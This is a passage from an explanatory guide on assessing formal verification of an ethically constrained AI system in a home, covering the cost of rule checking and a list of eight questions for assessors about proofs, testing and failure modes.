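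These are worst cases, though, and modern solvers handle many large satisfiability problems quickly. Designers can help by keeping rules simple. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, conclude this one", with no negations or alternatives, a computer can derive all the conclusions in time proportional to the total length of the rules. An assessor therefore learns more from asking whether the verifier finished its search, and what the engineers left out to make that possible, than from knowing that the general problem is hard.

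### Questions for an assessor

1. What exactly does the proof establish: what the system believes, what it attempts, or what happens to people?
2. Which assumptions connect the proof to the test results, and do words such as "fire" mean the same in both?
3. What is the failure rate for each serious kind of harm, and how many independent trials support it?
4. Which contexts were too rare to test, and what does the system do in them?
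5. Who judged the ethical test cases, where did they disagree, and which affected people had no say?
6. Can a learned component permit something that the rules forbid, or prevent something that they require?
7. What happens if the system finds no permissible action, runs out of time or gets no reply from a human?
8. Which changes to the home, its software or its residents would invalidate the evidence, and who is responsible for noticing them?
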